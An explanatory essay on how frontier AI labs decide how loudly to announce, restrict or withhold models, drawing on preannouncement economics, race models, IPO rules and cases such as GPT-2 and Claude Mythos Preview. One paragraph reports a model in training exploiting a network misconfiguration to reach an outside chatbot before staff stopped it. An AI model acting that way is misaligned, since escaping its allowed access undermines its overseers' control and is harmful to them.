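# How frontier AI labs choose between publicity, secrecy and quiet release, and what it does to public trust

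## What a model release involves and what makes it loud or quiet

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in the world. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Each time a lab has a new model, it has to decide who may use the model and how much to tell the public about it.

Frontier AI labs have no settled way of releasing models. OpenAI put ChatGPT online in November 2022 as a "research preview" with little publicity, then launched GPT-5 in August 2025 after a long build-up. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept it from the general public. Some models are never released outside the lab. The choice matters because few people can properly test a frontier model themselves, so most of what the public knows about it starts with something the lab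 decided to publish.

A model is stored as a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer needs to run it. Most people use models through a chatbot. Programmers and businesses more often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model on the lab's servers. Either way, the weights stay with the lab, so it can monitor use and cut off anyone who breaks its rules. A lab can also publish the weights for download. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model and disable its safety controls, and the lab has no practical way to withdraw it.

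Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged these options in six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access (such as a chatbot), API access, downloadable, and fully open, which includes the training data and code. More open levels make outside research easier and misuse harder to control. *Beyond Release* (2025) adds that releasing a model is different from giving people access to it. Free weights are of little use to someone whose computer cannot run them, while millions of people can use a closed model through a simple chat window. For questions of publicity, access is therefore open when anyone can sign up and use the model, whether or not the weights are public, and restricted when the lab picks the users.

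### The path from training to general release

OpenAI described its path from research to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of November 18, 2026. The fullest account is in the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In the first stage, research, OpenAI trains and tests a model without internet access. In the second, internal deployment, staff use the model for real work, for example in an employees' version of ChatGPT, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. The last stage is external deployment, to customers. Before a model moves to the next stage, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review.

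During the internal stage, labs use their best models to write code and produce training data, so models that no outsider has tried help build the ones customers later get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment for this reason.

Outsiders usually see a model before the public does. Before GPT-4o's launch in 2024, OpenAI gave early versions to more than 100 external red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave. They came from 29 countries and had access for several months, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. After testing, a lab may run a limited preview for selected customers only. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes one such preview, which Amazon's cloud business offered in a single US region to organizations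 on an allow-list. General release, when anyone can sign up, is the last step.

These steps are hard to separate in practice. Google's *Gemini models*, a reference page for developers, sorts models into experimental, preview and stable versions, and Google reserves the right to swap an experimental model for another without notice. Gemini 2.5 Pro went through previews dated March 25, May 6 and June 5, 2025, before the stable version arrived that June, so it has at least four possible release dates.

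### The choices inside a release

A release looks like one event, but the lab is making at least six decisions:

- who gets access
- when they get it
- what to say beforehand
- what to claim on the day
- what safety information to publish
- what to do with the old model

It can make any of them loudly or quietly, and being loud about one does not commit it to being loud about the rest.

Labs can publicize restricted access to a model widely or list it quietly among other updates. OpenAI's *Changelog*, a running list of updates for programmers, has an entry for August 7, 2026 on two new tiers of its Daybreak program, which gives approved defenders models for security work. Anthropic named its own restricted-access program for defenders Project Glasswing and announced it publicly. The lab does not always decide on access alone. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page includes a notice that the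 company had restored a previous version, Mythos 5, to a set of US organizations once the US government approved.

A lab can time a release loudly, by naming a date and counting down to it, or quietly, by releasing the model on an ordinary weekday without announcing the date. It can also talk about a model beforehand without giving a date. Any public statement about a product before customers can use it is a preannouncement, even if it isn't a sales pitch. In August 2026 OpenAI warned that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest risk level for cyberattack ability in the company's safety framework, as 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI confirmed this on September 1 in *Path to Astra*, a post about safeguards that also publicized the model's capabilities to a very large audience.

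A lab can make large claims on release day or none at all. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it advertised "near-human levels of comprehension and fluency on complex tasks." In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan contrasted that kind of launch with OpenAI's habit in the same period of updating its models with little publicity and few new benchmark numbers (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models). Customers could be using a noticeably different model without having read about it.

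Labs report most safety information in a system card, a document covering a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. Anthropic publishes one each time it releases a model, and OpenAI has promised to publish the findings from its safety framework with each frontier release. Neither practice covers a model that stays inside the lab, however much the lab uses it. The law does not yet fill this gap. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, but does not specify what they should tell the public.

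Labs also retire old models, because each one they keep running costs money. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic says this cost is roughly proportional to the number of models it serves. Retirement is normally quiet. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page promises API customers at least six months' notice for a generally available model, three for a specialized variant and sometimes only two weeks for a preview. The notice is an email and a row in a table. OpenAI gave o3 only this routine notice, telling developers on June 11, 2026 that the model would leave the API on December 11. Anthropic instead publicized its retirement of Claude Opus 3, which took effect on January 5, 2026. It had already promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it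 described this as its first full retirement process, which includes an interview with the outgoing model.

### Four combinations of publicity and access

The two choices people most often confuse are how loudly a lab announces a model and how widely it opens access. Labs announce models both loudly and quietly, whether access is wide or limited.

| | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
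| Loud announcement | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Quiet announcement | Gemini 2.5 Pro update, May 2025 | Anthropic's "Model 2", August 2026 |

Anthropic announced Fable 5 as a general release, which is the familiar case. Fortune (2026) covered it as the first model from a significantly more powerful class to reach the wider public. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview just as publicly but let only selected organizations use it.

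The Gemini update reached a great many people, some of whom were told almost nothing about it. Google replaced the version of 2.5 Pro that people were using, and 9to5Google (2025) noted that the Gemini app did not signal the change. Programmers could tell from the new date in the version name, but people chatting on a phone had no way to tell.

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in a long technical risk report that anyone could read, but did not launch it or offer it to customers. Anthropic said its staff used the model "heavily" for coding, data generation and agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps by itself). The company had no plans to release the model and called it one of many exploratory versions, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

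### Fanfare, hype, quiet release and secrecy

Fanfare is heavy publicity around a release, whether or not the claims are accurate. Hype is publicity that claims or hints at more than the available evidence supports. A lab can create fanfare without hype by holding a large event and saying only things that its tests support, while a single vague post suggesting a breakthrough is hype with almost no fanfare. Hype also differs from lying. Chan stresses that exaggerated claims need not be deliberate, because it is hard to know how well a model performs. A claim that goes beyond the evidence on launch day may also still turn out to be true.

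Much of the hype comes from outside the labs. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* traces how a rumor spreads on X: a leaker with about 34,000 followers posts something, an account with more than 130,000 repeats it, and investors and writers add their own theories. In a thread already full of excitement about the next Anthropic update, one commenter remarks that it is the company's style to release updates "unceremoniously." A lab can keep quiet and still get hype, though how much its own staff add to it with hints varies from case to case.

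A quiet release makes a model available with little or no announcement. Secrecy means keeping a model, or facts about it, from outsiders altogether. A stealth test falls between the two, because users try an unannounced model under another name or without knowing it, so they have access to the model but don't know which one it is. Secrecy is harder to maintain than a quiet release. In March 2026, for example, Fortune first reported that Mythos existed, after a data leak and before Anthropic had said anything about it.

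Withholding a model is different from withholding facts about it, and people often argue past each other about "openness" because they mean different things by the word. Solaiman separates access to the model, the information outsiders need to analyze its risks (such as test results), and what they would need to copy it (such as training code). A lab can release any of these without the others. Google's Imagen and DeepMind's Gopher were closed systems that the public knew about. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview on the day it declined to release the model generally (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). OpenAI did the reverse with GPT-3. It sold access through its API, but outsiders had to work out the sizes of the models behind it by testing them.

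Solaiman warns that a lab can cherry-pick the samples it shows from a closed model, and outsiders who cannot run the model have little to check them against. A system card for a withheld model is therefore useful, but less useful than the same card for a model that outsiders can test.

### Audiences and public trust

How loud a release is also depends on the audience. Labs have at least six audiences: ordinary users, business customers, investors, people they want to recruit, rival labs, and governments. Information reaches them through different channels. For example, labs email shutdown notices to the developers who use the model. Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed paperwork to sell shares to the public, so investors had their own reasons to read the announcement. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the public high-level summaries and giving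 regulators and trusted outside reviewers the sensitive details.

Public trust is people's willingness to rely on a developer. It combines a belief that the developer is competent, meaning that its models work and it can keep them under control, with a belief that it is honest and well-intentioned. People can hold either belief without the other, so a single launch can strengthen one and weaken the other.

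When Anthropic launched Claude 3, it reported that Opus scored 86.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 academic subjects, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Chan found that the GPT-4 figures dated from March 2023, and that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores. Chan did not think it unreasonable of Anthropic to use OpenAI's published numbers, and still judged Claude 3 slightly better from personal use. A reader who learns this might well still consider the model capable but trust the next benchmark chart a bit less.

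In autumn 2026 OpenAI disclosed that on September 20 a model in training had exploited a network misconfiguration to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to the company's account, as reported by 日本時事新聞, monitoring caught the behavior within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. The incident makes OpenAI look less able to contain its models, and a less candid company might not have disclosed it.

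Charnock and colleagues argue that this sort of disclosure builds trust, partly because outsiders can check later claims against the record it leaves. They did not measure this effect, and their argument is mostly about honesty. They concede that a developer may attract scrutiny from the public and regulators if it reveals how much freedom its internal models have or how little human oversight they receive.

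## What labs gain and lose from publicity

A lab's audiences all read the same launch announcement, and a sentence that pleases one can hurt the lab's standing with another. Economists worked out much of the logic of such announcements long before frontier labs existed, mostly by studying computer and software companies that announced products well before they could ship them.

### Customers who wait for the next product

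An announcement can win customers before the product is on sale. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) models a market in which a product is worth more to each user when more people use compatible ones, as with an operating system. When an old technology has many users and a better, incompatible one is on the way, everyone who buys the old one in the meantime adds to its installed base (its existing users) and makes it harder for the next person to choose the new one. The first people to switch benefit least, because few others use the new product yet. Farrell and Saloner call the resulting tendency to stay with the old technology "excess inertia."

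A preannouncement works against this inertia. If some buyers hear about the new product and hold off, the old installed base stops growing and the new product launches with buyers already waiting, which sometimes decides which technology wins. This can hurt buyers, because a market can also move to the new product too eagerly and strand everyone who owns the old one. Farrell and Saloner found the overall effect on welfare ambiguous.

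This theory probably fits AI chatbots only loosely. A chatbot user loses little when other people use a different chatbot, and can switch next month. The effect should be stronger for a company that builds its software around one lab's API, because switching later means redoing its prompts and tests and retraining its staff. So a lab has the most to gain from an early announcement when a large business customer is about to commit to a rival.

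If a true announcement can freeze a rival's sales, a false one can too. Vaporware is the industry's word for a product that a company announces long before it ships, if it ships at all. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) argued that some vaporware is deliberate, with a firm naming a release date it doesn't expect to meet to dissuade competitors from developing something similar. They found that 47% of 123 key software products announced in advance between 1985 and 1995 were more than three months late. Lateness doesn't prove intent to deceive, though. In a 1995 Standish Group survey, 84% of US software projects missed their deadline, their budget or part of their feature list, and most of those teams were presumably not trying to mislead anyone.

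A firm that announces a future product usually has a current one, and its own customers can also decide to wait. *Vaporware* (2008) treats a misleading announcement as a trade-off between delaying rivals' sales and losing the firm's own. The announcement is profitable only if the firm's market share is small enough and the promised product is enough of an improvement on the existing one. A small firm has few sales of its own to lose and can delay many of its rivals'. This conflicts with the usual view that dominant firms use vaporware to keep newcomers out. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* supports the usual view, at least in theory, by showing why an incumbent facing a possible entrant might announce untruthfully.

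Subscriptions reduce the risk that announcing a better model will hurt an AI lab's current sales. A monthly subscription covers whatever model is current, so customers have little reason to put off subscribing until the next one arrives. The risk is greater with business customers, who may not want to spend three months adapting a product to a model that the lab has just said it will replace.

### An invented example: how sure does a lab need to be?

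The following numbers are invented to show how the gains and losses combine. Suppose a lab with 10 million subscribers releases a new model. A loud launch brings in 800,000 trial users. If the model meets their expectations, 25% of them stay. If it doesn't, 10% stay and 1% of existing subscribers cancel. A quiet launch brings in only 200,000 trial users, but 35% of them stay because they came with a use for the model.

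| Launch | New subscribers who stay | Existing subscribers who cancel | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud, expectations met | 200,000 | 0 | +200,000 |
| Loud, expectations missed | 80,000 | 100,000 | −20,000 |
| Quiet | 70,000 | 0 | +70,000 |

Let p be the chance that the model meets expectations. The loud launch gains 200,000p − 20,000(1 − p) subscribers on average, or 220,000p − 20,000. Setting this equal to the quiet launch's 70,000 gives p = 90,000 ÷ 220,000, or about 41%. If the chance is lower than that, the lab gains more subscribers on average from a quiet launch.

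The answer depends heavily on how many existing subscribers the lab has and how many of them cancel. If disappointment makes 3% of them cancel instead of 1%, the lab loses a net 220,000 subscribers when a loud launch fails, and the break-even chance rises to 290,000 ÷ 420,000, or about 69%. If the lab has only 1 million subscribers and 1% cancel, a failed loud launch loses 10,000 existing subscribers and keeps 80,000 new ones. That is a net gain of 70,000, the same as from a quiet launch. On these numbers, a small lab does at least as well with a loud launch as with a quiet one, even if the launch fails, while a large lab risks losing many subscribers.

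The calculation overstates the benefit of heavily publicized launches because it treats p as fixed. The more a lab promises, the more people expect, and the less likely the model is to satisfy them. The calculation also leaves out the cost of serving 800,000 trial users and any damage to trust that appears after the first round of cancellations.

### Investors, recruits and believable claims

Investors can reward publicity too, but the evidence suggests they do so selectively. Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2007) found that stock returns after software and hardware preannouncements were positive over the long run, with the gains going to firms that kept updating the market on the product's progress. Short-run returns were positive only for firms that gave specific information about the product. A record of reliability increased both short-run and long-run returns. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra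 (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals*, found that the stock market valued announcements positively when they contained evidence and were hard to reverse, and did not react to those that lacked evidence and were easy to reverse.

Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that missed a promised product introduction date and found that announcing the delay cut the firm's market value by 5.25% on average. All of this evidence comes from listed companies, mostly selling conventional products. A private AI lab raising money from a few large funds can show them results under a confidentiality agreement, so its public posts may matter less to those investors than these studies suggest.

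Economists call an action a costly signal if it is believable because a bluffer would lose too much by copying it. A lavish launch event costs a lab with a weak model as much as a lab with a strong one, so it shows confidence only if the lab has to earn the money back from repeat customers. A specific date, price or test result is a better signal, because a bluffing firm will suffer when it fails to deliver. AMA's *Scholarly Insights* (2017), a digest of marketing research, gives this as the reason specific preannouncements are more credible. Opening access on the day of the announcement is better still, since anyone who doubts the claims can try the model immediately.

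Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker can make it for free and drop it later, as a lab can with "Our next model will surprise people." *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) models product preannouncements as cheap talk and shows that they can still convey some information about quality if the firm has a reputation to protect. By that logic, hints are most informative from a lab that has been right before and expects to need people to believe it again, and least informative from one that badly needs money now.

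Outsiders can check some claims directly, so a lab can be believed without making a sacrifice or having a good reputation. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an accompanying version written for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, so readers can accept the proof without trusting OpenAI. The same post calls the unreleased model behind the proof "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra." The proof was one very impressive data point for that claim, but readers otherwise had to take OpenAI's word for it.

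The post presumably interested mathematicians and AI researchers looking for a job, but there is little evidence that publicity helps labs recruit. The available evidence links recruitment to money. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) reported that the first of the two labs to reach the US stock market stood to gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centers and talent. If so, a lab that impresses investors also becomes better able to recruit researchers, whether or not they read its launch posts.

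### What rivals learn

The Navier–Stokes proof is the clearest documented case of one lab reacting to news of another's progress. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a Millennium Prize. OpenAI says that it heard rumors on September 1 that two of these problems had been solved, and that it then set its new internal model to work on all the open ones. It later moved its effort to Navier–Stokes and had a proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

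The rumor was partly wrong. OpenAI later traced it to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and learned that they had solved a related problem but not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI also credits a jump in its own model's performance, so the rumor was not the only cause. Still, the belief that somebody else had shown it could be done was enough to redirect a very large amount of computing. The publicity also had a downside for OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) led with the argument over outside mathematicians' unpublished research and whether researchers can safely use a lab's tools for work they haven't published.

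Announcements can also lead competitors to retaliate in other ways. INSEAD Knowledge, summarizing the research on preannouncements, notes that retaliation is more likely in fast-growing markets and where patents are strong, because firms defend the areas they have committed to. AI is a fast-growing market. Competitors may respond with a new product or, where patents block that, with a change in marketing.

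Safety warnings have the same problem, because a lab can rarely describe a dangerous ability without revealing that it has built a model with that ability. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this as a game between two labs, in which one finds proof of a hazard and decides whether to publish it. Publishing lets defenders patch their systems, and confirming the hazard gives the rival a reason for caution. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the rival also learns that it may be behind. Labs with a valuable lead lose the most if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. In one of Ding's numerical illustrations, 18% of advanced labs with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Adding a confidential channel that reaches somewhat fewer defenders than publication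 does reduces that 61% to 8%.

The percentages come from parameters that Ding chose, so they don't measure how often real labs behave this way. The reasoning about motives is more useful. If a lab's only reward for warning people is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, the warning is a costly signal, and the lab's willingness to accept a competitive disadvantage is evidence that warning people does more good than harm. If the warning also brings publicity or some other reward, that inference fails, because the lab might have published it anyway. Ding uses Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview as an example, and says that public records cannot establish whether it changed OpenAI's release schedule.

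### When knowing more about rivals makes a race safer

Race models address the broader question of whether it helps if labs generally know how far along the others are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the others, where e ("enmity") measures how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

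The paper compares the risk of disaster under three levels of knowledge about teams' capabilities. For two teams with the maximum enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, its formulas give a risk of zero when neither team knows any capability (even its own), 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when all capabilities are public.

The risk rises from private to public knowledge because close races are more common than races between two weak teams. A team with only private knowledge cuts safety if it knows it is weak, and a weak team wins only when the other team is weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close behind, however strong they both are. This order can reverse when the teams care less about losing and cutting corners matters more. With e and µ both at 0.5, the risk is 78% with private knowledge and 67% with public knowledge. Complete ignorance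 is still the safest, at 50%, though no lab could choose it.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the top score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allowed for luck and were much less pessimistic about information. In their model, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when small leads nearly always settle the race. Otherwise it tends to help, because competitors who discover that they are far apart compete less hard, although those who discover that they are close still cut corners.

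Their historical examples are about states, but they also bear on announcements. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." The United States could not see the true gap, believed it was behind and built rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The Sputnik satellite, launched in 1957, was a real demonstration, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. The bluff and the honest demonstration both sped up the rival, though for different reasons. These examples were chosen to illustrate the model, so they cannot count as tests of it.

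It also matters whether each lab can tell that its rival has stopped racing, which Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model in *Racing to Ruin*. The paper opens with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. In the model, if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, stopping first can be pointless, and both may race until disaster. Learning sooner usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. When the firms only partly trust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore break an agreement that would otherwise have held, though a larger improvement restores it.

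A product launch shows rivals a model the lab finished some time ago, but not whether the lab is now training a stronger one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this by assuming that others see a firm's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such races in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Paired participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their chance of a setback at the end. The researchers had planned to test whether a higher maximum risk (90% instead of 60%) made people more careful, and found no significant difference. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if they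 had seen their opponent do so in the previous round. Being behind also seemed to matter, but that result was weaker and depended on which variables the researchers included. The participants played a short game with far less at stake than a lab has, and I would not be surprised if companies responded more to money and less to mood.

At least one lab's safety policy depends on its competitive position. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic narrowed its policy in early 2026 so that it would delay a potentially catastrophic model only while it believed it had a significant lead. A rival's announcement can therefore directly affect how careful Anthropic has promised to be. In principle, an exaggerated announcement could too, though no source documents that happening.

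### Governments and the stock market

Claims that impress customers can alarm officials. A lab that calls its model the most powerful ever, and potentially dangerous, gives a government a reason to step in. By June 2026 this had also become a problem for investors considering Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) pointed to the government's power to shut the company down.

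Preparing for one changes what a lab can safely say. US law restricts publicity in three phases, which Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, a blog post, sets out clearly:

- Before the company publicly files its registration statement, it may not offer shares, and "offer" is broad enough to include publicity that stirs up interest in them. Breaking this rule is called gun-jumping.
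- After the public filing, the company can pitch to investors in person and circulate a preliminary prospectus.
- Once the shares are trading, some requirements last another 25 days, and then the ordinary disclosure rules for listed companies apply.

A confidential filing does not end the first phase, which helps explain why Anthropic's notice of June 1, 2026 was so brief. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that it had not yet set the number or price of the shares. OpenAI's notice a week later used almost identical language, according to The Context (2026), because both companies were relying on Rule 135, which allows only a bare announcement.

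A lab can still launch models, because separate rules protect ordinary business communications, including factual information that a company regularly gives its customers. A post about what a model does today is therefore safer than a prediction about next year's revenue. Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposed Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework* (2026) explains that on May 19, 2026 the SEC, the US stock market regulator, proposed widening these protections. Bloomberg's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026) reported that a week later the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said he would welcome reform of the gun-jumping rules, which the SEC had not updated in more than 20 years. Maynard Nexsen's *SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting* estimates that the proposed changes could apply from 2027 at the earliest.

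Custom partly determines how cautious companies are in practice. Renée Jones, a former SEC official, told The Information that managers and their lawyers are usually very careful before a public offering. SpaceX was much more vocal before its own, and the article suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might do the same.

Both labs kept talking publicly about growth and danger at the same time. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* lists what happened in about two weeks that June. Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown or pause in frontier development, filed its confidential paperwork for a share sale and released Claude Fable 5. OpenAI proposed an international body with the power to slow AI down, filed its own paperwork and was offering business customers two free months of its coding tool. A charitable reading is that the labs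 wanted rules that would bind their competitors as well as themselves. A less charitable one is that they gave up nothing by issuing warnings, and that the launches and share sales showed their real commitments.

Both readings can be true of the same company. A lab gives nothing up by calling for everyone to slow down as long as nobody acts on it, but a sincere lab would say roughly the same thing if it thought that slowing down alone would only let someone else take the lead. Outsiders can better tell the two apart by looking for restraint that costs the lab sales.

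By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken different tones. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes OpenAI restricting Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers and warning customers that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic, which was closer to its offering, advertised new models that would interrupt customers less, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. The timing fits the idea that a lab leans toward growth as it approaches a share sale. But customers had also been complaining about refusals, a simpler explanation that Axios gives and that fits equally well.

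## Announcing a model while withholding or delaying it

A lab that announces a powerful model and then declines to sell it appears to be giving up revenue out of caution. It also gets a lot of attention, because a model sounds more impressive when its maker is afraid of it. Both have been true since the first well-known case, in 2019.

### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI had trained it in four sizes, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 1.5 billion. It published a paper and the smallest version but withheld the larger ones and the training data. The press presented GPT-2 as an AI "too dangerous to release."

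OpenAI's own reasoning was milder. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) argues that a flexible text generator could be put to both good and harmful uses, and that releasing the model one size at a time would let OpenAI study the risks of each size before releasing the next. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such systems.

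OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months. In August 2019, when the 774-million-parameter version was out, OpenAI said it planned to release the largest version within a few months, but might reconsider if a research partner found something worrying or people used the public version maliciously. Neither stopped it from releasing the full model that November.

By then OpenAI had some evidence about the danger. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The largest model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the one below that, so the last increase in size added little credibility. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that they could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far," only some discussion of spam and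 phishing.

This doesn't settle whether the caution was justified. OpenAI could not see what people did with a model they had downloaded, and it acknowledged it could not know about every threat. It's also possible that the people most interested in spam already had cheaper tools. The clearest lesson is that withholding a model only works until others release similar ones. Other groups had released larger language models since August, so anyone who wanted one could get it elsewhere. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, saying it wanted to give the field a complete test case.

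Researchers at the time complained mostly about the publicity. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which had staged the release of its own model, Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted." Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the purpose was to set a precedent. He argued that if AI researchers would one day have to handle something truly dangerous, they needed examples of how to do it, and somebody had to create the first ones. OpenAI also made some use of the attention by ending its final GPT-2 post with a job advertisement.

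Staged release works only while the lab controls access to the model. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI began offering through a hosted service in 2022. The company intended to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

### What Anthropic said about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic revived the practice on April 7, 2026, with a much more capable model and a more specific danger. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said the model had found nearly all of them without human steering and had worked out how to exploit many of them.

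It described three flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Another was 16 years old and was in a line of widely used video code that automated tools had tested five million times. For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a document without revealing its contents. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. A match proves that Anthropic had written the details down by April, but not that the flaw was serious or that the model found it unaided.

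The company did not plan to make the Preview generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It also promised a public report on the results within 90 days.

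Anthropic's main argument was that defenders needed to find and repair as many flaws as possible before other developers, perhaps including less careful ones, reached the same level. It expected them to do so before long. Anthropic would not make similar models generally available until it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test these first on a less risky Claude Opus model.

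Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the invite-only release a departure from how companies had released proprietary frontier models until then. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model's 244-page system card was the first Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling.

Banks and governments took the announcement seriously enough to get involved. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. Anthropic was already talking to US officials about the model's abilities, and it later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked closely with them from about late April on what became a June 2 executive order. The offices involved included the Treasury, the Commerce Department, and the White House's cybersecurity and science offices.

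### The dispute over "too dangerous to release"

Critics attacked different parts of the claim. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic had left out evidence people would need to judge it. The announcement gave no false-alarm rate, for example. A tool that finds 3,000 real flaws is much more useful if it issues 4,000 warnings than if it issues a million, because maintainers have to check them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the danger was exaggerated. Jameison O'Reilly, a security specialist, questioned how much the findings mattered in practice. That doubt is reasonable, because many break-ins start with a stolen password or a known but unpatched flaw, and an attacker who has either doesn't need a new flaw.

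These objections don't all support the same conclusion. Khlaaf's objection to the announcement could be entirely right even if the model was as capable as Anthropic said. O'Reilly's concerns what attackers need today, while Anthropic was mostly worried about what they could do once finding new flaws became cheap.

Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, dismissed the restricted release of Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing" (Machine Herald, 2026). Within days, OpenAI was restricting a model of its own, which Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026) described as a response to Mythos Preview. OpenAI began giving it to a small group of vetted security teams on May 7. Altman may still have been right about Anthropic's tone, but OpenAI evidently didn't think restricted access was only a marketing trick.

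Some early evidence went beyond the examples in Anthropic's announcement. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports that the Preview completed a 32-step network intrusion exercise and found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. The Firefox result is more useful to a skeptic because the browser's developers can say whether a reported flaw is real. Such an exercise shows that a model can carry out a long attack in a test network, which may have weaker defenses than a real one.

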